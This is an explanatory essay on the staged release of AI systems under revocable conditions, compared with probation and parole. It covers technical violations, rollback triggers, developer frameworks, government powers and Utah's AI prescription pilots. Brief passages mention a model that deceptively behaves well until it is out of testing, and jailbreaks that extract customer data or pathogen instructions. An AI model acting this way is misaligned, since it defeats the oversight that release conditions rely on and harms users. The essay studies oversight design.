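# Staged release of AI systems under revocable conditions, and the problem of technical violations

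## Release under conditions, for people and for AI systems

Staged release means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system more users, powers or autonomy step by step, with each step depending on the results of the last. A developer might open a new model to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers, then to the public, and let it act without human approval only at the end. Each stage can carry deployment conditions, requirements that must hold for the system to stay in use at that stage. If a condition fails, the developer, or in some cases a government, can restrict or withdraw the system.

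Criminal justice has worked in a similar way for much longer. Probation and parole let people with criminal convictions live outside prison under rules, and an authority can send them to prison if they break those rules. In both settings, the decision-maker allows release without being sure that it is safe, monitors what happens and keeps the power of recall. The rules in both settings also cover some harmless conduct, so a person or an AI system can break one without hurting anybody, and the authority must then decide how seriously to treat the breach.

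### How probation and parole work

Community supervision is the general name for probation and parole. A court imposes probation instead of prison, while parole follows time in prison and covers the rest of the sentence. US federal courts also use supervised release, which is supervision that a judge adds to a prison sentence and that starts when the person gets out. About 3 million Americans are on probation at any time and about 700,000 are on parole, according to *Unreasonable Probation Requirements Are Sending People to Jail* (Dholakia, 2025).

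The U.S. Supreme Court explained the reasoning behind parole in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), a case that two Iowa parolees brought after the state returned them to prison without a hearing. The Court wrote that states grant parole knowing that many prisoners may offend again. It cited a 1960s estimate that 35 to 45 percent of parolees went back to prison, and took this as a sign that parole boards often deliberately chose release in borderline cases. A high rate of return to prison therefore does not by itself show that supervision is failing, because a board that takes more chances on release will also send more people back.

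The rules are mostly the same for everyone. Dholakia, who writes for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, says people under supervision usually have to meet 18 to 20 requirements a day. They must meet their officer, sometimes several times a week, pay supervision fees, take drug and alcohol tests, and keep a full-time job. They must also be home by a curfew that can start at 6 p.m., and ask permission before they move house, change jobs or leave a set area. The Robina Institute's *Understanding How Supervision Conditions Are Set for People on Parole and Probation* (2024) found that parole boards in Connecticut and Iowa imposed standard conditions automatically, and that these made up most of the conditions a parolee faced. Judges who set probation terms relied on plea deals, which gave prosecutors a lot of influence over the terms.

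The Court noted in 1972 that conditions serve two purposes. Some forbid behaviour that the authorities think dangerous, such as drinking or keeping certain company. Others, such as duties to report, take tests and ask before moving, keep the supervising officer informed. The U.S. Probation Office, Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Standard Conditions of Probation and Supervised Release*, which begin with a duty to report within 72 hours of leaving prison, describe the rules partly as the minimum tools officers need to stay informed. A missed appointment injures nobody, but it leaves the officer without that information. Critics argue that the list of conditions now goes beyond both purposes. *One Size Fits None*, by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, contends that courts have used standard conditions to create punishable offences far beyond the criminal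 law.

The supervising officer is usually the one who detects a violation, through check-ins, test results, monitoring devices or news of an arrest, and the officer has a good deal of discretion about what happens next. The response can be anything from a spoken warning to revocation, which means ending a conditional freedom or permit over a broken condition. Rules for the federal system, as amended in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Violations of Supervised Release* (2025), sort violations into three grades:

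| Grade | What it covers | Must the officer tell the court? | Commission's guidance on revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serious violent, drug and weapons offences, and any offence that carries more than 20 years | Yes, promptly | "generally appropriate" |
| B | Other offences that carry more than a year | Yes, promptly | "often appropriate" |
| C | Lesser offences and breaches of rules alone | Not if the breach is minor, isolated and without undue risk, and no court instruction requires it | "may be appropriate" |

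As an exception to the grades, federal law requires revocation when a person on supervised release refuses a drug test, even though refusing is not a crime. Congress thus attached its heaviest response to a breach whose main effect is to deprive the officer of information.

Revocation requires a hearing, though a much less formal one than a trial. Under *Morrissey*, the parolee gets a prompt preliminary inquiry before someone other than the officer who made the report, and later a fuller hearing before a neutral body. The parolee is entitled to written notice of the alleged violations, to see and answer the evidence, to call witnesses, and to get written reasons for the decision. In *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court gave probationers the same hearings but left the right to a state-paid lawyer to be decided case by case.

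The hearing body first decides whether the person broke a rule, which is a question about past facts. It then decides what to do, which requires predicting whether the person can live outside prison without doing harm.

The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Michigan, the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation is more likely than not (Michigan Courts, *The Violation Hearing*), so a judge can revoke probation over a new crime before any jury has heard the case. In North Carolina, the evidence need only "reasonably satisfy" the judge, and hearsay is admissible (Markham, *Sufficient Evidence of a Probation Violation*).

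In the United States, a person on supervised release can be sent back to prison over an alleged crime even after the charges are dropped. Edgardo Esteras was on supervised release after a drug conviction when police arrested him for domestic violence. Prosecutors dropped the charges at the alleged victim's request, but a federal judge still found that he had violated his conditions and ordered 24 months in prison. In *Esteras v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court sent the case back because the judge had considered retribution for the original crime, not because of a problem with the proof. When a court decides whether to revoke supervised release, the statute allows it to consider only forward-looking aims, such as deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation.

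### Technical violations and how many there are

A technical violation is a breach of a supervision rule that involves no new crime. Common examples are missed appointments, failed drug tests, broken curfews, unpaid fees and skipped treatment sessions. A new-offence violation is a further crime. The line between the two is less clear than the names suggest. John Morrissey, on parole for passing bad cheques, had bought a car and obtained credit under an assumed name, given police a false address after a minor accident, and failed to tell his parole officer where he lived. The officer recommended prison for "his continual violating of his parole rules". Some of these violations look like paperwork failures, but others resemble the conduct that first sent him to prison.

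The best national figures come from the Council of State Governments (CSG) Justice Center, a nonpartisan nonprofit that has surveyed all 50 state corrections departments since 2018. Its *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration* reports that state prisons took in 497,000 people in 2023. Nearly 200,000 of those admissions, or 40 percent, were for violations of probation or parole. These included over 110,000 for technical violations, more than one in five of all prison admissions.

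People imprisoned for technical violations make up a large share of admissions but only about 8 percent of prisoners at any one time, because they stay for less time than other prisoners. An earlier edition, *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration* (Saunders, 2024), estimates that there were about 119,000 prison admissions for technical violations in 2021, and about 80,000 people in prison for them on a given day. Dividing the second figure by the first implies a typical stay of around eight months. The same calculation for all state prisoners gives two and a half years. These lengths of stay are rough, because prison populations were still falling that year.

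Here, as in the CSG Justice Center's *Glossary*, an "admission" means one person entering prison once because of a violation, whether for a short sanction or to serve out the sentence. Someone who enters twice in a year for short sanctions counts twice.

The totals also depend on a fair amount of estimation. Only about half the states could supply every figure for 2021, and Saunders and her team filled the gaps statistically. Their 95 percent confidence interval for technical admissions that year, the range in which the true number plausibly lies, was about 61,000 to 176,000. The 2023 figure should be read with similar uncertainty in mind.

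Violations are also hard to classify. Many people enter custody before a court has dealt with a new charge. The prison records a technical violation, and states typically don't change the entry when a conviction follows months later. Most states count a violation as a new offence only when there is a new felony conviction, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Confined and Costly* (2019), so violations recorded as technical can include misdemeanours and new arrests. Researchers disagree about how many technical violations involve a new crime.

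Some omissions lower the count. California sends parole violators without a new felony conviction to county jail, so prison counts exclude them, and Alabama reported only people serving short sanctions. In 2021 the technical share of supervision admissions ranged from 15 percent in Connecticut to nearly 98 percent in Kentucky. Differences in conduct cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so much of it must come from differences in law, enforcement and record-keeping. The CSG Justice Center's *Methodology* warns that state figures are not necessarily comparable.

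### The same terms for an AI system

An invented example shows how the vocabulary carries over. A retailer uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, for customer service. At stage one, the agent drafts replies and a human sends them. At stage two, it answers 50,000 customers directly, and at stage three it can also issue refunds. The agent is now at stage two, where its deployment conditions are that it never gives one customer's details to another, keeps its error rate under a set limit, and files a log of its actions every Monday. One week the log arrives on Wednesday, and the reviewers read it and find that nothing went wrong.

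The agent has committed a technical violation in the extended sense, since it broke a deployment condition without any demonstrated harm. The retailer now has choices much like the parole officer's. It can fix the scheduling fault and carry on. It can order a rollback, returning the system to an earlier version or a more restricted stage, so that humans send the replies again. Or it can withdraw the agent, removing it from its users altogether, a step a government might also impose.

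The retailer could also have settled its response ahead of time. A rollback trigger is a signal fixed in advance, such as two late logs in a month, that starts a rollback or a review. Graduated sanctions are responses that start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of violations. For example, the first late log might lead to a note in the file, the next to daily logs, and continued lateness to a return to stage one.

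Each choice risks a different mistake. If the retailer withdraws the agent over the late log, 50,000 customers go back to a telephone queue and nobody is any safer. This is a false alarm, an action against a case that would have caused no harm. Suppose instead that the retailer does nothing and the next week's log is also late. During the delay, a customer uses a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past an AI model's safeguards, to collect other customers' home addresses. The retailer has then missed a harm by failing to act on a case that caused one. Tighter rules generally reduce missed harms but increase false alarms. They can also lead to revocation churn, repeated cycles of release, violation, removal and return that do not reduce harm. For example, the retailer might pull the agent, patch it, restore it and pull it again over the next late log.

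Which breaches should end an AI system's release? Revoking for every breach would treat the late log like the leaked addresses. Waiting for proven harm would ignore any warning the late log gave, and the retailer relies on logs to find out about everything else, much as a parole officer relies on check-ins. Developers and governments now attach conditions to AI releases that go well beyond log deadlines, but the same choice arises for each of them. The answer depends largely on whether that sort of breach predicts harm and whether a quick, mild response works as well as removal. Criminal justice has decades of records and some controlled trials on questions like these, while AI release has a short history. The comparison offers evidence and hypotheses to test on AI systems, but it cannot prove anything about them by itself.

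That caution is justified. The Supreme Court found that the Fourteenth Amendment protects even a parolee's conditional liberty and that losing it is a "grievous loss", which is much of the reason for the hearings. An AI product may have no such protection, so a developer might reasonably withdraw one on evidence too weak to send a person to prison. Parolees also face conditions because they have been convicted of a crime, whereas AI systems usually face them because nobody yet knows what the systems will do.

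People on parole and AI systems also differ in their motives. Fear of prison can change what a person does, though a person can also miss an appointment because the bus did not come. The log in the example may be late because a server crashed, and any penalty falls on the company, which may or may not respond by improving the agent. Some parole safeguards do not depend on rights or motives, however. The Court also wanted hearings because society loses when an authority revokes parole on wrong information or misjudges how much a breach matters. A retailer that pulls a working agent over a clerical error bears a smaller version of that loss.

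## The conditions now attached to AI releases

### From staged release to deployment corrections

The best-known early staged release was OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

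Anyone could download each version and keep it, so evidence of misuse in May could have stopped the August release, but OpenAI could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described a different arrangement called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it through an online service. This lets the developer see and limit what they do with the model, and rollback depends on that control.

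O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer could do with it after a release goes wrong. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, and started from the view that testing before release will miss some dangers. Test methods are immature, attackers find uses that nobody planned for, and a deceptive model might behave well until it is out of the test. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. The authors sorted the possible responses into five groups:

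- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones (an "allowlist").
- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- Capability restrictions filter dangerous outputs, shorten the model's working memory or reduce how far it can act on its own.
- Use restrictions ban high-stakes applications or cut off access to tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown runs from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

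Two hypothetical cases show how a company might choose between limiting a model and removing it. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, and users find that AI agents built on the model finally work well. Journalists then discover that political forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, tracks down the culprits and lifts the limit some months later. In the second, attackers use a leaked rival model to write jailbreaks faster than the company can block them, and the company's model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers online, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it removes the model completely until it has retrained its defences.

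Developers can apply these restrictions by hand or set them to start automatically. O'Brien and colleagues thought automatic triggers made sense for fast-moving failures and for thresholds that a company had promised to respect. They also wanted people to be able to act, because monitoring can miss a problem. Their scheme covers only models that the developer still controls, and they called the same restrictions largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

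### What developers have promised

Companies set many of the conditions on their own models through published safety frameworks. In the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the company names a level of dangerous capability, tests for it, and promises to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches that level. The frameworks differ more in what would make the company stop and in the exceptions it allows itself.

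In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model at either level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

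The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches one. A model that reaches such a level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. People inside the company judge that argument.

Anthropic made the firmest promise and later loosened it. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A version published in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Under the new text, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Testing can partly establish the state of Anthropic's safeguards, on which the old condition depended, but the new one also requires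 a judgement about competitors.

All three frameworks focus on the decision to release, so a model not yet widely released is the easiest to restrict. In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Limiting a model to approved customers is the allowlist from the O'Brien toolkit, applied from the start rather than after an incident.

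### What governments can require

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order also states that it is not intended to create a licensing or preclearance system. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to another law firm, Pillsbury, developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

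PBS reported that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing in May because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official has since described it as final. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, Rubin and colleagues note. A developer that skips the 30-day preview breaks no rule, so the government has nothing to revoke.

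The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. The European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission decides whether a case calls for such a step. The Act set its enforcement powers over these models to begin on 2 August 2026.

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, the Act comes very close to having a rule on technical violations. If a provider has not registered the system, drawn up the required declaration or attached the EU's conformity mark, the national authority must order the provider to fix the problem. If the provider does not, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict the system or have it recalled, even if nobody has come to harm. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk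 systems.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state withdraw a model.

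### Utah's acne pilot, step by step

Utah has spelled out stages, and what happens when something fails, in more detail than these governments. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The first period can last up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length. The office has let several companies' AI systems refill existing prescriptions this way. Since 5 October 2026, a system made by Nolla Health has also been able to start people on new acne treatment.

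A patient pays at least $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone from five angles. The system then proposes a treatment plan. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may choose only from low-risk creams and gels, such as topical tretinoin and clindamycin. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, built-in rules called hard stops block them or pass them to a human. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any time.

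The company's own account, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), gives three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
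| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

Other accounts differ from the table. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving prescriptions in stage 1, daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. The state's FAQ, like the company, describes two physicians and a monthly sample, so the table is probably more reliable.

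To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the FAQ, the system must also not have missed any hard stops. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

The 95 percent test is imprecise with a sample this small. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. If the true rate is exactly 96 percent and the state scores one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, the system would have about a one in five chance of scoring below 95 percent. A system with a true rate of 92 percent would have almost a one in five chance of passing. Failing the better system would do little harm, since physicians would only keep approving its prescriptions for longer. Passing the weaker one would let it prescribe without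 prior approval, though a physician would still review every case within about a week.

The office has set stricter thresholds for Legion Health's system, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions. It needs more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests and then 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A mistake with a psychiatric drug can do more damage than one with acne cream, and doctors probably agree more often about whether to continue a drug than about which one to start. These differences could justify the stricter thresholds, even though the office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one.

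Utah's rollback triggers are a critical system failure, a data breach and a severe adverse event. The company must report any of these to the state within 24 hours. The autonomous part of the service then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case, which is the most supervised stage.

The trigger is broad because, as the FAQ words it, an adverse event counts even if the AI did not cause it. A data breach also triggers the rollback, although having doctors check prescriptions does not fix a breach. The FAQ gives no criteria for ending the pause. The rollback also depends on the company reporting the event that will end its system's autonomy. Utah has some protection if the company does not report, because outside auditors review the system's decisions with patients' identities removed, and patients can complain directly to the office.

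The pilot could also end for reasons unrelated to the AI's conduct. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end any agreement at any time and for any reason. Its agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), can also end if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on an amendment. Federal law is another uncertainty. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, which the state cannot waive.

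The FAQ states that a company has no property right or licence in taking part. A parolee's liberty, by contrast, has constitutional protection.

### Three kinds of condition

The conditions described so far fall into three kinds, according to what a breach indicates. Some are limits on harm, and a breach means that somebody has already been harmed. Others are warning signals, such as a low agreement rate, which officials or developers believe tend to come before harm. The rest concern paperwork or process, such as filing a report on time.

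| Condition | Kind | Stated response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No severe adverse event (Utah) | Limit on harm | Autonomy pauses and physicians review every case |
| No data breach (Utah) | Limit on harm | The same |
| 95 percent agreement with physicians (Utah) | Warning signal | No move to the next stage |
| No missed hard stop (Utah) | Warning signal | No move to the next stage |
| Safeguards in place at a given capability level (developers) | Warning signal | No release, subject to the company's exceptions |
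| Incident report within 15 days (California) | Process | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| Registration and conformity mark for high-risk systems (EU) | Process | Order to fix, then restriction or recall |
| 30-day government preview (US order) | Process | None, because it is voluntary |

Some conditions are hard to classify. Utah's "critical system failure" could mean a wrong prescription that hurt a patient or a crash that hurt nobody. A missed hard stop, such as a prescription for a pregnant woman, may cause no injury, but it is more alarming than a disagreement about which cream to use. Classification also depends on how much people know. Developers treat the ability to help make a biological weapon as a warning sign because it would make a catastrophe easier, but they have no record of past catastrophes to check their thresholds against.

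Nolla's agreement mixes these kinds of condition. It forbids the company to sell patients' data, which protects them from direct harm. The company must also register as a business in Utah, send its terms of service to the office before launch, and keep its advertising from implying that the state endorses the product. A breach of the endorsement rule would provide very little evidence about whether the system prescribes safely. The rule that Nolla must label adverts is more than administrative, though, because an unlabelled advert inside the app might mislead a patient.

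### Where the response is fixed and where it is not

Utah's fixed responses mostly concern harm. A severe adverse event automatically sends the system back to full review. The benchmarks also have a fixed consequence, but only when a company asks to move to the next stage. If agreement between Nolla's system and the physicians fell from 96 to 88 percent during stage 3, a physician would review each disagreement that came to light. But neither the FAQ nor the company's account gives a level at which the system must return to an earlier stage, so the office would have to decide whether to send it back.

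It would first have to notice the fault. With a 10 percent random sample, each wrong prescription has a one in ten chance of being reviewed, unless the patient reports a problem. If the system made 20 wrong prescriptions in a month, there would be about an 88 percent chance that the sample included at least one. Reviewers would probably find a common fault within a month or two, but they could miss a rare and serious one for much longer.

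The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier agreement with Doctronic, a company whose system refills prescriptions, has graduated sanctions with only two steps. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), if Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, it may have to give the office fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If it cannot produce a plan that satisfies the office, the agreement ends. The same steps apply to a late monthly report and a failure to protect patients, and the office decides whether to start them and whether the plan is good enough.

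Utah's office may respond to a missing report by requesting more reports, which is gentler than the US federal rule that makes revocation mandatory after a refused drug test. Requesting more reports is sensible if an employee forgot to send a file. If a company was hiding injuries, it would be a weak response, and the office would probably need to use its general power to end the agreement.

The office has already had to use its discretion once in public. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called on Utah to "immediately suspend" the Doctronic pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The board's 11 doctors objected to how the state had set up the pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted them before the state approved it. The board also argued that it was best placed to judge whether refills met the standard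 of care. The office refused to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, it replied that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase.

Since then, a working group from the board has met regularly with the office to discuss new proposals. The office has also tightened Doctronic's terms without suspending it. Doctronic could originally apply to reduce physician review once its system had filled 250 prescriptions in total. It now has to fill 250 within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

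## Three views of whether revocable release can keep AI safe

Utah's medical board wanted the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot at once, while the state's AI office kept the pilot running and tightened its terms. Writers on AI safety disagree in much the same way about released systems. Some want strict conditions and prompt withdrawal when a developer breaks one. Others want only a few conditions, each tied to a real danger, and mild initial responses to violations. A third group doubts that either approach is enough, because a released system may be hard or impossible to take back.

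The three views are the strict, the graduated and the sceptical. Few people hold any one of them in its pure form, and much of the supporting evidence comes from fields other than AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made arguments from all three.

### The strict view: act on the breach

Supporters of strict conditions think small breaches tend to come before disasters. The best-known evidence is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned hours before the launch that cold weather put the seals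 at risk and advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

Vaughan first took this for ordinary misconduct by managers who knew the danger and broke the rules anyway. But in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear decision process and followed it consistently. Engineers could not observe the seals during a flight, so they looked for damage afterwards and tried to fix the cause, for example with a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the seal problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". A plainer name is tolerated deviation, in which an organisation departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

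Her 1996 book also describes how people at NASA minimised or explained away unwanted test results, and how knowledge stayed within separate parts of the organisation, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return with seven people aboard. Vaughan joined the investigation board, and its findings were similar to those on Challenger.

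The same thing could happen with a released AI system. Suppose a company lets an AI agent change customers' accounts on condition that staff review every change within a day. Staff review 97 percent of the changes in March and 93 percent in April, and nobody is harmed in either month. By summer the managers think of 90 percent as normal. Then the agent starts making a harmful mistake in changes that nobody checked.

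On the strict view, the company should have acted in March, when it could have easily restored full review. The quiet months that followed were weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 5 percent chance of serious failure each month has about a 74 percent chance of going six months without one.

Vaughan's work only partly supports this argument. She studied one organisation after a disaster, so she could not show how often people tolerate deviations without harm. NASA also had procedures and followed them. A strict condition would have helped only if the people who wanted to launch could not redefine acceptable risk after each flight. Supporters of the strict view therefore care about who sets a limit, and when, as much as about how strict it is.

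Fixed rules are also supposed to resist commercial pressure. When a company finds a breach, withdrawing the system loses revenue immediately, while the harm from leaving it in use is uncertain and may fall on other people. The managers deciding may have spent years on the product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the commercial race to the bottom "very real", although he also believes companies can push each other towards better safety practices. A promise made before anyone knows how much money is at stake takes the decision away from people under that pressure.

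The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite generally prefer milder methods, but in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) they explain well why an inflexible rule can be powerful. They compare a regulator that must punish every offence to an army that has burned the bridges behind it. The army cannot retreat, so its enemy knows that any advance will mean a bloody battle. Similarly, a company facing such a regulator knows that it cannot bargain.

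Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm that expects to negotiate may sensibly put off obeying a rule, even when obeying would benefit it more than it cost. Delay at least postpones the firm's costs, and it may also win concessions. An AI developer that expected several rounds of talks over a broken condition would have the same reason to wait.

The case for acting early is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose withdrawing a system would cost $50 million and would certainly prevent the feared harm. If that harm would cost $50 billion, withdrawal is worth it once the chance of harm passes one in 1,000. If the worst outcome were $100 million in mistaken refunds, the chance would have to pass one in two. A breach can easily be strong enough evidence to justify withdrawal in the first case and far too weak in the second. The argument depends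 on estimates of the worst case, which for AI are mostly guesses.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced AI models to aeroplanes and proposed requiring developers to put their models through technical testing and audits. If a model does not meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed". An aviation authority can likewise ground a type of aircraft over a defect before it causes a crash.

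In the parole debate, the equivalent claim is that people who break the rules are often also committing crimes. Researchers who studied parolees sent back to prison in Pennsylvania made this case in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that many of these crimes don't appear as crimes in the records. A parole hearing is quicker and easier than a trial, so officials often deal with a new offence that way and record only a technical violation. One standard violation in Pennsylvania is labelled "assaultive behavior". People who stop reporting to their parole officers may be hiding from the police.

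The researchers also say that officers usually try written warnings, treatment and other light responses first, and that parolees rarely go back to prison for a first technical violation. If so, a person the board returns to prison for breaking rules has probably broken several, and the last violation may look trivial only when considered alone.

Some scholars also think that breaking supervision rules shows how willing a person is to meet society's expectations. *Seeking Success*, an article by former federal prosecutors published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes this argument fairly, though it disagrees with the strict view. The nearest equivalent for AI would be evidence about the developer. A company that neglects its incident reports may also be careless about matters an outside reviewer cannot see, such as how well it protects the model from theft.

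### The graduated view: few rules and small first steps

Supporters of graduated responses doubt that a typical breach is strong evidence of danger. Breaking the conditions of supervision does not necessarily mean that someone threatens public safety or will commit a new crime, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Safely Cut Incarceration, States Rethink Responses to Supervision Violations* (2019). The prosecutors in *Seeking Success* partly blame the rules for breaches. Standard conditions forbid alcohol even to people whose crimes had nothing to do with drinking. Vague bans on associating with felons can apply to a son living with a parent who has a criminal record.

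The number of rules matters too. A very reliable person with 20 independent conditions and a 99 percent chance of keeping each one in any month has about an 18 percent chance of breaking at least one in a month and about a 91 percent chance of doing so within a year. With enough rules, almost everybody breaks one, so a violation no longer separates dangerous people from the rest. An AI system with dozens of deployment conditions would have the same problem, and reviewers would learn little from a violation.

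Strict enforcement also takes up officers' time. The American Probation and Parole Association recommends that an officer supervise no more than about 20 high-risk, 50 moderate-risk or 200 low-risk people. According to *Seeking Success*, caseloads in Maryland have passed 200. An officer who pursues low-risk people for missed curfews has less time for those who might hurt somebody. A small government office with a few AI specialists would have to make similar choices about how to spend its time.

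The prosecutors would keep revocation for serious or repeated violations that endanger public safety, and use lighter sanctions for the rest. Maryland uses a detailed table to grade violations and set sanctions according to the person's risk level. Responses range from an officer's praise for keeping the other conditions to electronic monitoring, home arrest and limits on travel. In California, an officer can seek up to 10 days in jail for someone who breaks the rules repeatedly and on purpose.

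The criminologists Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner came to a similar position through experiments. Researchers in three California counties randomly assigned probationers to ordinary or much more intensive supervision. Petersilia and Turner (1991) found nearly the same arrest rates in both groups, and their *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (1993) reported no fewer arrests under close supervision in a trial at 14 sites.

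Petersilia and Turner warned that programmes for high-risk people should expect more violations, especially if they enforce technical conditions vigorously. If strict enforcement produces more violations and no fewer arrests, an agency has a good reason to put less emphasis on technical violations. They wanted a graduated range of punishments, from warnings and restitution, through community service and different levels of supervision, to prison. Courts would choose among them based on the crime, the person's record and the threat to the community. They still saw a use for intensive supervision, as a punishment somewhere between ordinary probation and prison.

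Ayres and Braithwaite worked out the most complete version of graduated response, though for businesses rather than offenders. They start from the mixed motives of the people inspectors deal with. Some companies obey the law only when it pays, but most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may care about profit one day and about doing right another. Companies that obey only when it pays will exploit a regulator that relies solely on persuasion, while punishing everyone insults the people who meant to comply, and they stop trying.

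Their solution borrows a strategy from game theory called tit-for-tat. The regulator starts by cooperating, punishes the company at once if it cheats, and forgives it if it returns to compliance. The political scientist John Scholz had shown that this strategy tends to produce cooperation in a simple model in which each side gains from cheating a cooperative opponent but both do badly if both cheat.

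Ayres and Braithwaite replaced the single punishment with a series of steps, which they drew as an enforcement pyramid. The last column of this table suggests how each step might look for a released AI system:

| Step | Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Possible version for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Reviewers explain the breach and agree on a repair with the developer |
| 2 | Warning letter | Formal notice with a deadline |
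| 3 | Civil fine | Fine that grows with each missed deadline |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | Charges against managers who hid an incident |
| 5 | Plant shutdown or temporary loss of licence | Rollback or temporary suspension |
| 6 | Permanent loss of licence | Withdrawal |

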